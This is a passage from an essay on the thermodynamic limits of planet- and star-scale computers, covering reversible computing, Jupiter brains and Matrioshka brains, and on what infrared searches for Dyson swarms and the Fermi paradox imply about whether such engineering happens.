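If each calculation erases one bit, Kurzweil's figure is about 10¹³ times too high. The gap may be even wider, because a calculation usually involves many bits. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023), by Caleb Scharf and Olaf Witkowski, also gives about 10⁴⁷ bit operations per second for a structure around the Sun. They estimate that adding or multiplying two ordinary decimal numbers could take about a thousand bit operations.

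Colder computers could erase more bits per joule, because the Landauer limit falls in proportion to temperature. *Slysh haloes* (2026), a paper on the waste heat of cold computers, notes that a joule is enough for thirty times as many erasures at 10 K as at room temperature. But this saves energy only if the heat leaves the system at a low temperature. A refrigerator that releases the heat at 300 K needs at least 29 joules of work for every joule it removes at 10 K, so each erasure uses at least thirty times the limit at 10 K, which equals the limit at 300 K.

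Space is at 2.7 K, so moving from 300 K to that temperature would gain a factor of about 110. But cold surfaces radiate very slowly. To give off the Sun's output at 3 K, the radiators would have to form a sphere about half a light year in radius. Black holes are colder than space, but one with the Sun's mass is only about six kilometres across and couldn't absorb that much cold radiation.

The table shows how much of the gap each change could close.

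| Change | Largest gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Release the heat near the temperature of space | Two powers of ten | Radiators half a light year from the Sun |
| Collect light from every star within 73 light years | Less than four powers of ten | Only a signal sent today could reach the farthest by 2099 |
| Fuse all the hydrogen in Jupiter | Thirteen powers of ten, for five minutes | The fuel runs out |
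| Turn the Sun's entire mass into energy | Thirteen powers of ten, for two years | No known method |
| Stop erasing bits | No fixed limit | Errors, and losses in real circuits |

More energy also makes the heat problem worse. At 300 K, 10⁶⁰ erasures per second would give off 2.9 × 10³⁹ watts, and a sphere radiating this much would have a radius of 75 light years. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but each erasure would then take more energy. The only promising way to reach Kurzweil's figure is to avoid erasing bits, which he discusses in *The Singularity Is Near*.

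### Reversible computing

Charles Bennett, Landauer's colleague at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation without erasing information. It keeps a record of each step, copies the answer, and then runs the steps backwards to clear the record. This takes longer and needs more memory than ordinary computing.

The steps have to be reversible. One way is to use a gate with three inputs and three outputs that flips the third bit only when the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The gate leaves the first two bits unchanged, so running it again restores the original three. The Landauer limit sets no minimum energy loss for such a step.

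A reversible computer would still have to erase some bits. Correcting an error means replacing several possible wrong states with a single right one, which loses information. New data from outside also fill the memory and eventually have to be erased. Computers running on the Sun's output at 300 K could reach 10⁶⁰ cps only if they erased no more than about one bit per 7.5 trillion calculations.

Real circuits also lose energy to resistance and similar effects. In the simplest reversible designs, the loss per operation is proportional to speed, so a circuit that runs at a tenth of the speed loses a tenth as much energy on each operation. The builder needs more circuits to make up for their slowness. Suppose a device loses an energy ε₀ per operation when it runs at f₀ operations per second. With power P and N devices, the highest total rate is

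R = √(N P f₀ / ε₀)

For example, suppose a device running at a billion operations per second loses as much energy per operation as the Landauer limit. If each of the roughly 10⁵⁴ atoms in the planets were such a device, the Sun's output would support about 10⁵⁵ operations per second. This is nearly a hundred million times more than if every step erased a bit, but a hundred thousand times less than Kurzweil's 10⁶⁰ cps. A design with smaller losses would do better, so known physics doesn't rule out his figure. But it would be an extreme target even for a civilization that could use all the planets, and more so for one with only 73 years to reach it.

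Reversible hardware is still at an early stage. The best results come from superconducting circuits, which change state gradually enough to recover most of their energy. Gurses cites a measurement by Christopher Ayala and colleagues in Japan of 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per switching element at 4.2 K. That is less than the Landauer limit at room temperature, but it excludes the energy used for refrigeration. A perfect refrigerator would raise the total to 34 times the room-temperature limit, and a large modern helium plant would raise it to more than 100 times. Both totals are still far below the energy use of ordinary chip logic. But running 10⁶⁰ cps on the Sun's light would leave only 3.8 × 10⁻³⁴ joules per calculation, more than a hundred trillion times less than the superconducting circuits would use with a perfect refrigerator. The start-up Vaire Computing has tested a silicon chip that recovers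 part of its energy, but nearly all the world's computers still lose that energy as heat.

### Jupiter brains

Sandberg's 1999 paper describes several computers on the scale of planets and stars. Enthusiasts call the planet-sized kind "Jupiter brains", and Sandberg named his example Zeus. Zeus is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the Earth's mass. He estimates that a solid diamond sphere would collapse under its own gravity at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, so Zeus could not be much bigger.

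Most of Zeus is wiring. Sandberg assumed that each processor connects mainly to its neighbours, with 1 per cent of its links going to distant parts of the ball. Those long links still take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors, which form a layer less than a mile thick at the surface.

Zeus could store up to 10⁴⁷ bits and perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations per second, but it can use only as much power as it can radiate away as heat. At its working temperature of 4 K, that is 10¹⁰ watts, about the output of ten large power stations. This is enough to erase 2.6 × 10³² bits per second. At top speed, no more than one operation in about 40,000 trillion could erase a bit, so the design depends almost entirely on reversible computing.

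Sandberg's second design is a swarm of processors and collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun. It uses all the heavier material in the planets and could perform 10⁵¹ operations per second. It could also erase roughly 10¹³ times as many bits as Zeus, because it has far more power and surface area to lose heat from. Sandberg suggested combining the two designs by placing cold spheres for memory outside a hot swarm for processing.

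### Do nested shells help?

Bradbury's Matrioshka brain seems thrifty, because each shell of computers runs on heat that the shell inside it discarded.

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, worked out whether the extra shells would add any computing. A single shell at temperature T, around a star with surface temperature T* and power output L, can perform at most

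r = (4/3) × L / (k_B T ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

erasures per second. The last factor is the largest share of the starlight that an engine could turn into useful work. The 4/3 is there because radiation carries away more disorder than the same amount of heat passed on by contact. For the Sun and a shell at 300 K, the formula gives 1.7 × 10⁴⁷, close to the simpler estimate.

Now add an inner shell at temperature T₁ inside an outer one at T₂. Leaving out the constants, their combined rate is

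(1/T₁ − 1/T*) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T*

The inner shell's temperature cancels out, and the total is the same as for the outer shell alone. If the engines are less than perfectly efficient, adding an inner shell reduces the total. A Matrioshka brain whose computers run at the Landauer limit therefore has no advantage over a single shell.

Very cold shells also provide little extra computing for the material they need. A larger shell is colder, so it can erase more bits with the same energy, but it also needs more material. Wright found that the computing rate grows only as the fourth root of the mass. Doubling the mass adds about 19 per cent, and ten times as much computing requires 10,000 times as much mass. In his earlier review, *Dyson Spheres* (2020), he put the rate for the coldest possible structure around the Sun at about 10⁴⁹ operations per second, a hundred times that of a warm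 one. He concluded in 2023 that the best use of material is generally a small, hot sphere. If there is too little material to surround the star, the best place for it is as close in as the equipment can survive.

Wright allows for one exception. Nested shells do help if computers use far more energy than the Landauer limit and cooling them doesn't reduce that amount, because the same energy can then do useful work several times on its way out. Bradbury's design may be such a case, since each of its operations uses about 35,000 times the limit at 300 K. Wright's example has five shells, at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, which together do about 3.6 times as much work as the star's output could do if used only once. That would raise Bradbury's 10⁴² operations per second to perhaps 4 × 10⁴². The coldest shell would be about 1,500 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is.

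### Operations are not intelligence

All these figures measure operations, not intelligence. El Capitan performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second, more than Kurzweil's lower estimate for the brain, yet without suitable software it does nothing intelligent. Sandberg left software limits out of his paper but wrote that they might turn out to be more serious than the physical ones.

More speed also helps little with some problems. Suppose a planner faces a series of yes-or-no choices and knows no way to find the best combination except to check every one. Each extra choice doubles the work. A computer that checks 10¹⁷ combinations per second can handle 81 choices in a year. One that checks 10⁴⁷ per second, near the limit for a computer at 300 K using the Sun's entire power output, can handle 181. At Kurzweil's 10⁶⁰, the number rises to 224. A mathematical shortcut, if someone found one, might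 let a laptop handle more choices than any of these computers.

A larger computer could still run more minds, run them faster, or train AI systems on more data. How much intelligence this would add depends on the software, so nobody can calculate the gain from a planet's mass or a star's energy output.

### Beyond known physics

Claims that go further usually involve wormholes, computing at scales below the atom, or making new universes. A wormhole, a tunnel between distant places in space, could remove the signal delays in a very large computer. General relativity permits such a tunnel if something with negative energy holds it open. Physicists know of tiny negative energies, such as those between closely spaced metal plates, but they know of no way to produce enough. Sandberg and Kurzweil both treat wormholes as speculative.

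Computing below the scale of the atom has more support, because neutron stars contain matter as dense as an atomic nucleus. Nuclear processes can take as little as 4 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, about 250 million times less than the fastest changes in ordinary matter. But nobody knows whether such matter can hold the stable patterns that memory requires. Gurses also found that computing at smaller scales doesn't reduce the energy needed to erase a bit.

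Sandberg's third design, Chronos, would collapse into a black hole. It packs about 5 × 10³⁵ kilograms, the mass of 250,000 Suns, into a 100-kilometre sphere. By his formula for a non-rotating object, that much mass becomes a black hole at any radius below about 740,000 kilometres. He relied on rotation to hold the sphere up, but a sphere that small couldn't spin fast enough to prevent collapse, even at nearly the speed of light.

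Lloyd considered using a black hole as the computer. A kilogram of matter would have to fit within 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, and the hole would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. It could perform up to 10³² operations in that time, if black holes process information instead of destroying it. He wrote that no known technology could compress matter that much, and that only a theory of quantum gravity could settle whether the idea would work.

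The most extreme proposal is that intelligence could create and settle other universes. Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that doing so would let intelligence exceed any finite limit, but he calls the possibility speculative and says it depends on there being a way to do it. Sandberg notes that Frank Tipler, the physicist whom Vinge cited on immortality, objected that only a finite amount of information could pass into a new universe.

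A superintelligence "reshaping reality" could therefore mean either rearranging matter under fixed physical laws or changing the laws themselves. Turning Mercury into computers would be the first kind of change, and erasing each bit would still release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat. Raising the speed of light would be the second kind. Neither Kurzweil nor Sandberg offers evidence that anyone could change a physical law, and greater intelligence is no reason to expect it, since understanding a law doesn't give anyone the power to alter it. A superintelligence could simulate a world with whatever laws it chose, but the computer running the simulation would still be subject to ours.

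## Why the sky shows no sign of it

The heat that a large computer has to shed would also make it visible from far away. If intelligence regularly remakes its surroundings within a few centuries of inventing machines, older civilizations should have done so already, and astronomers should be able to see the results, but they have found none.

The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the puzzle over lunch in 1950, when he asked where everybody was. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 turned his question into an argument. Ships travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years, around a thousandth of its age. Tipler added that self-copying probes would make this cheap. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan makes the puzzle harder, because if probes from here could reach billions of galaxies, probes from a great many galaxies could already have reached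 us.

### Kurzweil's answer

In the 2002 talk published by Edge, Kurzweil predicted that SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, would fail, and said this would be as profound as success. Supporters of SETI reason that even if only one planet in a billion produces a technological civilization, there must be millions of them because there are so many planets. Kurzweil replied that these civilizations would have arisen at different times, and many would be millions or billions of years ahead of us. By his estimate, a civilization needs only a few centuries to get from mechanical calculators to filling its part of the cosmos with intelligence, so millions of them should already have done it.

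Kurzweil considered two explanations for why we see no sign of other advanced civilizations. Their light might not have reached us yet, or they might be hiding. He thought hiding unlikely, since every one of the millions of civilizations would have to make the same choice. He concluded that they very probably don't exist and that humanity is "in the lead".

Kurzweil admitted that it sounds incredibly unlikely that humanity, on one planet among trillions, is in the lead. He answered with a version of the anthropic principle, the idea that people can only observe conditions that allow them to exist. He said "we wouldn't be having this conversation" if humanity were not in the lead.

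Kurzweil's reply works only if an older civilization would have prevented humans from evolving. In that case, only the first civilization could wonder why it was first, and it would have no reason to be surprised, however many others might have arisen. But an older civilization might be too far away, leave inhabited planets alone, or never expand. In each case Kurzweil could have given the same talk even if many civilizations had come before ours. His reply assumes that older civilizations take over everything they can reach, which is the claim that the absence of any sign of them calls into question.

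Kurzweil's most ambitious claim, that a civilization might get around the speed of light, is also the hardest to reconcile with an empty sky. If a civilization could fill the universe in 300 years, one older civilization anywhere would be enough to fill the space around us, so the sky would be empty only if humanity were first in the whole universe. If light speed is a limit, the sky could be empty just because no civilization started early enough and close enough to us.

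### What astronomers look for

A swarm can't absorb starlight indefinitely without giving the energy back. The astronomers who search for swarms write this as

α + ε = γ + ν

Here α is the energy the swarm absorbs from starlight, ε is any energy it generates itself, γ is the heat it gives off, and ν is the energy it sends out in other forms, such as radio beams. All four are shares of the star's output. If ε and ν are small, a swarm that absorbs a tenth of the star's light gives off about the same amount of energy as heat.

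The heat from a swarm has a longer wavelength than the starlight. A surface at T kelvins shines most brightly at a wavelength of about 2,900/T micrometres. This is half a micrometre for the Sun and ten micrometres, in the infrared, for a swarm at 300 K. A star with a partial swarm would look slightly too faint in visible light and far too bright in the infrared. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review, describes another possible sign, a complicated flicker as the collectors cross in front of the star.

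Dust also absorbs starlight and gives it off as infrared. Astronomers can sometimes tell dust from a swarm because dust's infrared spectrum has bumps and dips at particular wavelengths, while a swarm's should be smooth. Fine dust also reddens the starlight that passes through it, whereas solid panels would block every colour equally.

### Searches among the stars

The first large searches used IRAS, an infrared satellite launched in 1983. Early studies, summarised in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014), concluded that a swarm was unlikely around any of 365 Sun-like stars within about 80 light years.

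In *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, Carrigan (2008) searched the IRAS satellite's catalogue of 250,000 sources, which covers 96 per cent of the sky, for spectra that matched a full or partial swarm at between 100 and 600 K. After he removed natural objects that look similar, very few candidates remained, and all were ambiguous. IRAS could have detected a swarm with the Sun's output up to about 1,000 light years away, a region with about a million Sun-like stars.

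Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, combined three newer surveys and examined about five million stars within roughly the same distance. They found seven candidates, all red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Each gave off unexplained infrared that would fit a swarm capturing 7 to 17 per cent of the star's light. In a later paper in the series, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found nothing odd about the stars themselves. The ones they studied closely showed no sign of being young enough to have the usual dusty disc.

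The infrared now seems to come from somewhere else. WISE, the satellite that measured it, has low resolution at these wavelengths, so a star and a faint galaxy far behind it can appear as a single source. Radio astronomers found sources close to three of the seven stars, and one turned out to be a distant galaxy with an active black hole. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) then checked whether the infrared was centred on the stars. In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) observed two of the stars with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope. The table gives Korn and colleagues' best-fitting swarm for each star and what astronomers have found since.

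| Star | Distance in light years | Swarm temperature | Share of light captured | What astronomers have found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 138 K | 8% | Radio source nearby, probably a galaxy |
| B | 690 | 275 K | 7% | Strong evidence of a background source |
| C | 720 | 187 K | 14% | Strong evidence of a background source |
| D | 690 | 178 K | 16% | Background galaxy, seen by Webb |
| E | 900 | 180 K | 8% | Background galaxy, seen by Webb |
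| F | 860 | 176 K | 17% | Marginal evidence of a background source |
| G | 820 | 100 K | 13% | Background galaxy, seen by radio telescopes |

Webb showed that the infrared attributed to star D came from a point about an arcsecond away from it. At the star's distance, that would be some 200 times as far as the Earth is from the Sun, whereas a swarm at the fitted temperature would lie closer to the star than the Earth does to the Sun. Ren and colleagues had found no problem with star D in the archive checks, so a candidate can pass those checks and still be a chance alignment with another source.

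Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the original team had underestimated the number of coincidences. A suitable galaxy lies within 3.25 arcseconds of roughly one star in 83,000. The team applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. But some of those stars were in the group only because a galaxy behind them had made them look bright. The same rate applied to all five million stars gives 60. Other checks would have removed many of these galaxies, so 60 is too high, but seven coincidences are no longer surprising.

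Even if all seven candidates are false, the search limits how common such swarms can be. If a fraction f of stars have swarms that the search would detect, the chance of finding none among N stars is (1 − f)ᴺ, which falls to 5 per cent when f is about 3/N. With five million stars, astronomers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1.7 million has a detectable swarm. The limit on all swarms, detectable or not, is weaker the more of them the search would have missed.

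### Searches among the galaxies

A civilization that spread through its galaxy and put swarms around most of the stars would be visible at much greater distances. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) reported a search of about 100,000 extended WISE sources, most of them galaxies, that found no clear case. Ordinary dusty galaxies are also bright in the infrared, so the search could rule out only civilizations using more than about 50 to 80 per cent of a galaxy's starlight.

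Two searches from 2026 are more sensitive. In January, *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) set limits from 19,617 galaxies by treating all the infrared from each one as possibly artificial. For waste heat at 300 K, at most about one nearby galaxy in 6,200 could be turning starlight equal to 21 per cent or more of the Milky Way's output into heat.

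In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, published in August, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) studied only 129 galaxies but modelled the stars, dust and black hole in each. They tested the method on 1,419 altered copies of the data, most with a simulated swarm added. The method could detect swarms that used at least 4 to 5 per cent of the light in galaxies that have stopped forming stars, and at least about 20 per cent in spirals that still form them. Adding a swarm to the model did not improve the fit for any real galaxy. Because the sample was so small, they could conclude only that fewer than 2.6 per cent of all galaxies have swarms using a quarter of their light.

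Curtis and colleagues dispute the first result because Huang's team left out galaxies with the infrared colours of intense star formation or an active black hole, and a galaxy full of swarms would have similar colours. Huang and colleagues had anticipated this objection and report that their limits hardly change when they include those galaxies.

Neither search would detect a civilization of modest size. Curtis and colleagues calculate that an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy next to ours, could detect humanity with confidence only after people had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 16 to 33 light years. But even slow ships would take at most about 100 million years to spread across a galaxy, so nearly every galaxy should be either untouched or fully settled.

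Very cold swarms are also hard to find with infrared telescopes. In 2016 Brian Lacki looked for whole galaxies enclosed in material barely warmer than space. He found none among about three million, but the result applies only to completely enclosed galaxies.

### Ruins and black holes

These searches can find only swarms that exist at the moment their light sets out. If a swarm lasts L years, and stars have been able to host swarms for 10 billion years, then the share of stars that have ever had one is roughly

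(share that have one now) × 10¹⁰ / L

Given the limit that at most one star in 1.7 million has a swarm now, at most 0.6 per cent of stars could ever have had one if swarms last a million years. If they typically last less than 6,000 years, every star could have had one.

Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, propose looking on the Moon for the remains of a swarm that broke up. Such a swarm would grind itself into dust, and starlight could push some of the grains out into the galaxy. Tough grains about 0.3 micrometres in radius might drift for hundreds of millions of years and travel thousands of light years. A few could land on the Moon slowly enough to survive. Its soil has been collecting such material for about four billion years, with no weather to destroy it. Image-recognition software would pick out odd grains for laboratory study.

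Nobody has reported finding a grain of artificial dust. If a cubic metre of soil contained none, that would rule out Sun-like stars typically releasing more than a tenth of the Earth's mass in durable artificial dust. Mercury has about half that mass, so every Sun-like star could have had a planet of Mercury's mass ground to dust without exceeding the limit. A stricter test would need more soil.

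Other researchers suggest looking near black holes. In June 2025, about 25 astronomers, engineers, computer scientists and philosophers met at MIT to discuss "Dyson Minds", enormous machine intelligences that would draw power from the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. Gas falling into such a black hole can shine as brightly as 260 billion Suns. In *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026) report that messages could take years to cross such a mind, so it might be more like an ecosystem than a single thinker.

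The participants considered waste heat the most reliable sign, but they also thought of ways a mind could hide it. It might store energy in the black hole's spin, release heat along the jets of gas that some black holes produce, or send power elsewhere and radiate it at a lower temperature. They recommended that future searches look through existing telescope archives for anything unusual, such as regular flickering from a source that should vary at random. Because a mind could hide in several ways, a search that found nothing would be weaker evidence that none exists.

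### Perhaps nobody is there

The simplest explanation is that civilizations are rare. People often estimate their number with the Drake equation, which multiplies the number of stars by factors such as the share with planets and the chance that life begins. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that people usually err by using a single best guess for each factor. Scientists are uncertain about some factors, especially the origin of life, by many powers of ten.

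"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives the example of a galaxy of 100 billion stars, in which nine factors are multiplied to give the chance that a civilization arises at each star. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the galaxy should contain 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none is practically zero. If each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average is still 100, because a few combinations produce very large numbers of civilizations, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21 per cent. Using ranges based on the scientific literature, the paper puts the chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way at between 53 and 99.6 per cent, and in the observable universe at between 39 and 85 per cent.

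Drexler and Sandberg had each worked out some of the boldest engineering in this subject, and the rarity of other civilizations is not evidence against any of it. If nobody else exists, the sky would look the same whether or not a planet can be taken apart.

### Perhaps they are on their way

Hanson and three colleagues proposed in 2021 that some civilizations are "grabby". They expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy, and keep new civilizations from arising there. If one starts at a distance D and expands at a speed v, the period between the first sight of it and its arrival is

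D × (1/v − 1/c)

where c is the speed of light. From a billion light years away, a civilization expanding at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before it arrived. At 90 per cent of light speed, the warning shrinks to 111 million years. Most observers would live either before they could see the expansion or in a region where it had already ruled them out.

This is a more careful version of Kurzweil's remark about the conversation. It needs no faster-than-light travel, and humanity doesn't have to be first, only early for its own region. Under the model, grabby civilizations would appear about once per million galaxies and may already hold nearly half the universe. If the model is correct, some civilizations do remake matter on the largest scale. But Hanson and his colleagues inferred the high speed of expansion partly from the lack of any visible expansion, so the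 empty sky can't also count as a successful prediction of the model.

### Perhaps they stay small or wait

In his transcension hypothesis, published in 2012, the futurist John Smart argues that advanced civilizations pack their computing into ever smaller and denser forms, until they inhabit something like a black hole and effectively leave the visible universe. Smart accepts that minds could turn matter into very powerful computers but rejects Kurzweil's second step, in which they spread outward. Vinge similarly guessed that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star.

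Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested in 2016 that civilizations might be waiting for the universe to cool. It cools as it expands, and erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. They estimated that a civilization that saved its energy for the far future could perform about 10³⁰ times as much computation. They called this idea the aestivation hypothesis, after the summer sleep of some animals.

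Charles Bennett, Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting brings no such gain. A computer has to put the disorder it produces somewhere, and the original argument was based on the assumption that it must go into the background of space. But the present universe contains vast amounts of matter that could become more disordered. A computer can move one bit of disorder into that matter for each bit it erases, and that rate doesn't improve with time. Stars also burn fuel that a patient civilization would presumably want to save. *Slysh haloes* suggests that a civilization that wanted to make its energy last might run its computers cold now instead of waiting, and its waste heat would then appear at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and radio.

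Building a swarm might also be infeasible, perhaps because no factory can copy itself without a whole economy behind it, in which case Armstrong and Sandberg are wrong. Or civilizations might be able to build one but not want to. A civilization content with 1 per cent of its star's light would have escaped nearly every search so far. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation could then be correct, and Kurzweil and Moravec would be wrong to expect intelligence to expand.

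Kurzweil's objection to the idea of hiding also applies to explanations based on choice. Suppose each civilization has a 95 per cent chance of staying small and quiet, and 100 older ones are close enough to see. The chance that all of them stay quiet is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Moravec would add that the few that expand end up with most of the matter. Choice explains the silence well only if there are few civilizations, or if something leads all of them to stay quiet.

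### How much the silence counts

Suppose someone starts by thinking that three views of large-scale engineering are equally likely. The first is that it is easy and usually done, so each older civilization has a 90 per cent chance of becoming visible. The second is that it is possible but seldom done, so the chance is 1 per cent. The third is that it is impossible. The table shows what that person should believe after learning that the sky shows no sign of such engineering, depending on how many older civilizations are near enough to see.

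| View | None | Three | 70% chance of none, 30% chance of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and usually done | 33% | 0.05% | 26% |
| Possible but seldom done | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| Impossible | 33% | 51% | 37% |

If there are no older civilizations, an empty sky is certain on every view, so seeing one doesn't change how probable each view is. If there are three, the chance that all stay invisible on the first view is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, and the probability of that view drops almost to zero. In the last column, where the number of civilizations is uncertain, it falls only from 33 to 26 per cent. The second view loses almost no probability relative to the third in any column, because the sky is nearly as empty if civilizations seldom remake it as if they can't.

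In the last column, anyone who still holds the first view must also now be more than 99.9 per cent sure that there are no older civilizations nearby. Kurzweil was right that someone confident that intelligence soon remakes its surroundings should conclude from the silence that humanity has no older neighbours. But if the person is instead confident that such neighbours exist, the conclusion should be that they rarely remake anything visible.

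The example assumes that civilizations decide independently and that the searches would have found any swarm. Both assumptions make the silence look like stronger evidence than it is, because a shared obstacle could stop every civilization and real searches miss cold, small or short-lived swarms.

Discoveries in biology could change what we can infer from the empty sky. Bostrom wrote in 2008 that he hoped probes would find no life on Mars. If life had begun independently on two planets around the same star, it would probably be common, which would remove one reason to expect few civilizations. The empty sky would then be stronger evidence that something usually stops civilizations from remaking planets and stars, or that they don't want to.
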